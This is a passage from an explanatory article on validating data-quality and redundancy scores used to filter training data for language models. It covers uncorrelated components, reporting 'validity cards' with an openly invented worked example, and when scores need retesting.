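Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are uncorrelated, and with normal distributions they are also independent. Yet each correlates at 0.71 with redundancy and at either 0.71 or −0.71 with length. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li and colleagues use a general version of this argument to show that data alone can't reveal which of many equally good sets of independent dimensions contains the intended construct. Identifying the right set requires outside evidence, such as human labels or constructed examples.

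ODiS has a related problem. If all 11 ratings count positively toward the first component, every later component must count at least one of them negatively, or it wouldn't be orthogonal to the first. The top texts on a later component may therefore rank high partly because they scored low on some quality. The researchers warn against reading a component as a single kind of meaning.

Forcing scores to be uncorrelated can also remove a real relationship, such as the one between difficulty and error rates. Developers may overstate how independent their scores are. *CuraWeb* describes its nine quality scores as highly independent, but its scores for writing and coherence correlate at 0.69.

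### What to report

*The Proxy Presumption* recommends that researchers publish their evidence on five "validity cards". The table adapts these cards to a score that treats an example as redundant if its embedding is close to another's. All the results in the table are invented.

| Card | What to report | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The variations tried and the agreement between them (0.75 is often considered good, 0.90 excellent) | Four embedding settings, 2,000 examples: 0.88 |
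| Convergent validity | Correlation with an independent measure, its interval, and that measure's reliability | 0.62 with human ratings of 300 examples (0.55 to 0.69); reliability of ratings 0.80 |
| Discriminant and incremental validity | Variance that nuisances explain, and what the score adds to them in predicting human labels | Length, topic and source explain 35% of the score; adding it raises explained variance in labels from 20% to 45% |
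| Known groups (optional) | Separation of clear cases, in standard deviations | Paraphrases score 1.1 above look-alikes (0.8 to 1.4); 23 of 100 refusal pairs with different rationales pass the cut-off |
| Criterion validity | Effect on an outcome, beyond nuisances, and on an outcome that should not change | Five runs per method: benchmarks 0.1 points above random removal (−1.2 to 1.4); compliance with harmful requests 5%, against 2% |

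The developer had agreed in advance to reject the score as a measure of redundancy if more than 10 refusal pairs were above the cut-off. By that standard, the score fails for refusals, and the higher compliance with harmful requests suggests that this failure matters. The developer could exempt refusals, or compare only their rationales and test the score again. For the rest of the pool, the report supports the claim that the score detects repeated content, but not that removing this content improves the model.

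Li and colleagues also suggest testing an outcome that the construct should not affect. Compliance with harmful requests is such an outcome here, because removing true duplicates should leave it almost unchanged. Their worked example, the gratitude score, covered only reliability and the discriminant card, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured what resources the full procedure requires in practice.

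### When to repeat the test

A new embedding model needs new tests of reliability, convergence and known groups, and a newly calibrated cut-off. When *CuraWeb* compared four embedding models, one was so sensitive to how texts begin that more than 40 per cent of its closest matches were wrong. A larger replacement isn't automatically safer, since the developers chose a model with 300 million parameters over one with 4 billion.

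A new base model requires new training comparisons, and any scores that depend on the model's probabilities must be recomputed. Even simple counts can change. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* notes that length and response ratio depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. A new language can change token counts and word rarities, so it needs its own paraphrases and look-alikes, checked by people who speak it.

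A correction can fail on a new data source even if the score and the model stay the same. Wang and colleagues fitted their regression separately to responses from four models and found that γ ranged from −0.23 to −1.28. A difference of 0.05 in the share of tokens that begin a step therefore changed the average probability per token by about 1 per cent for one source and 6 per cent for another. A correction fitted to the first source would leave most of the bias in the second.
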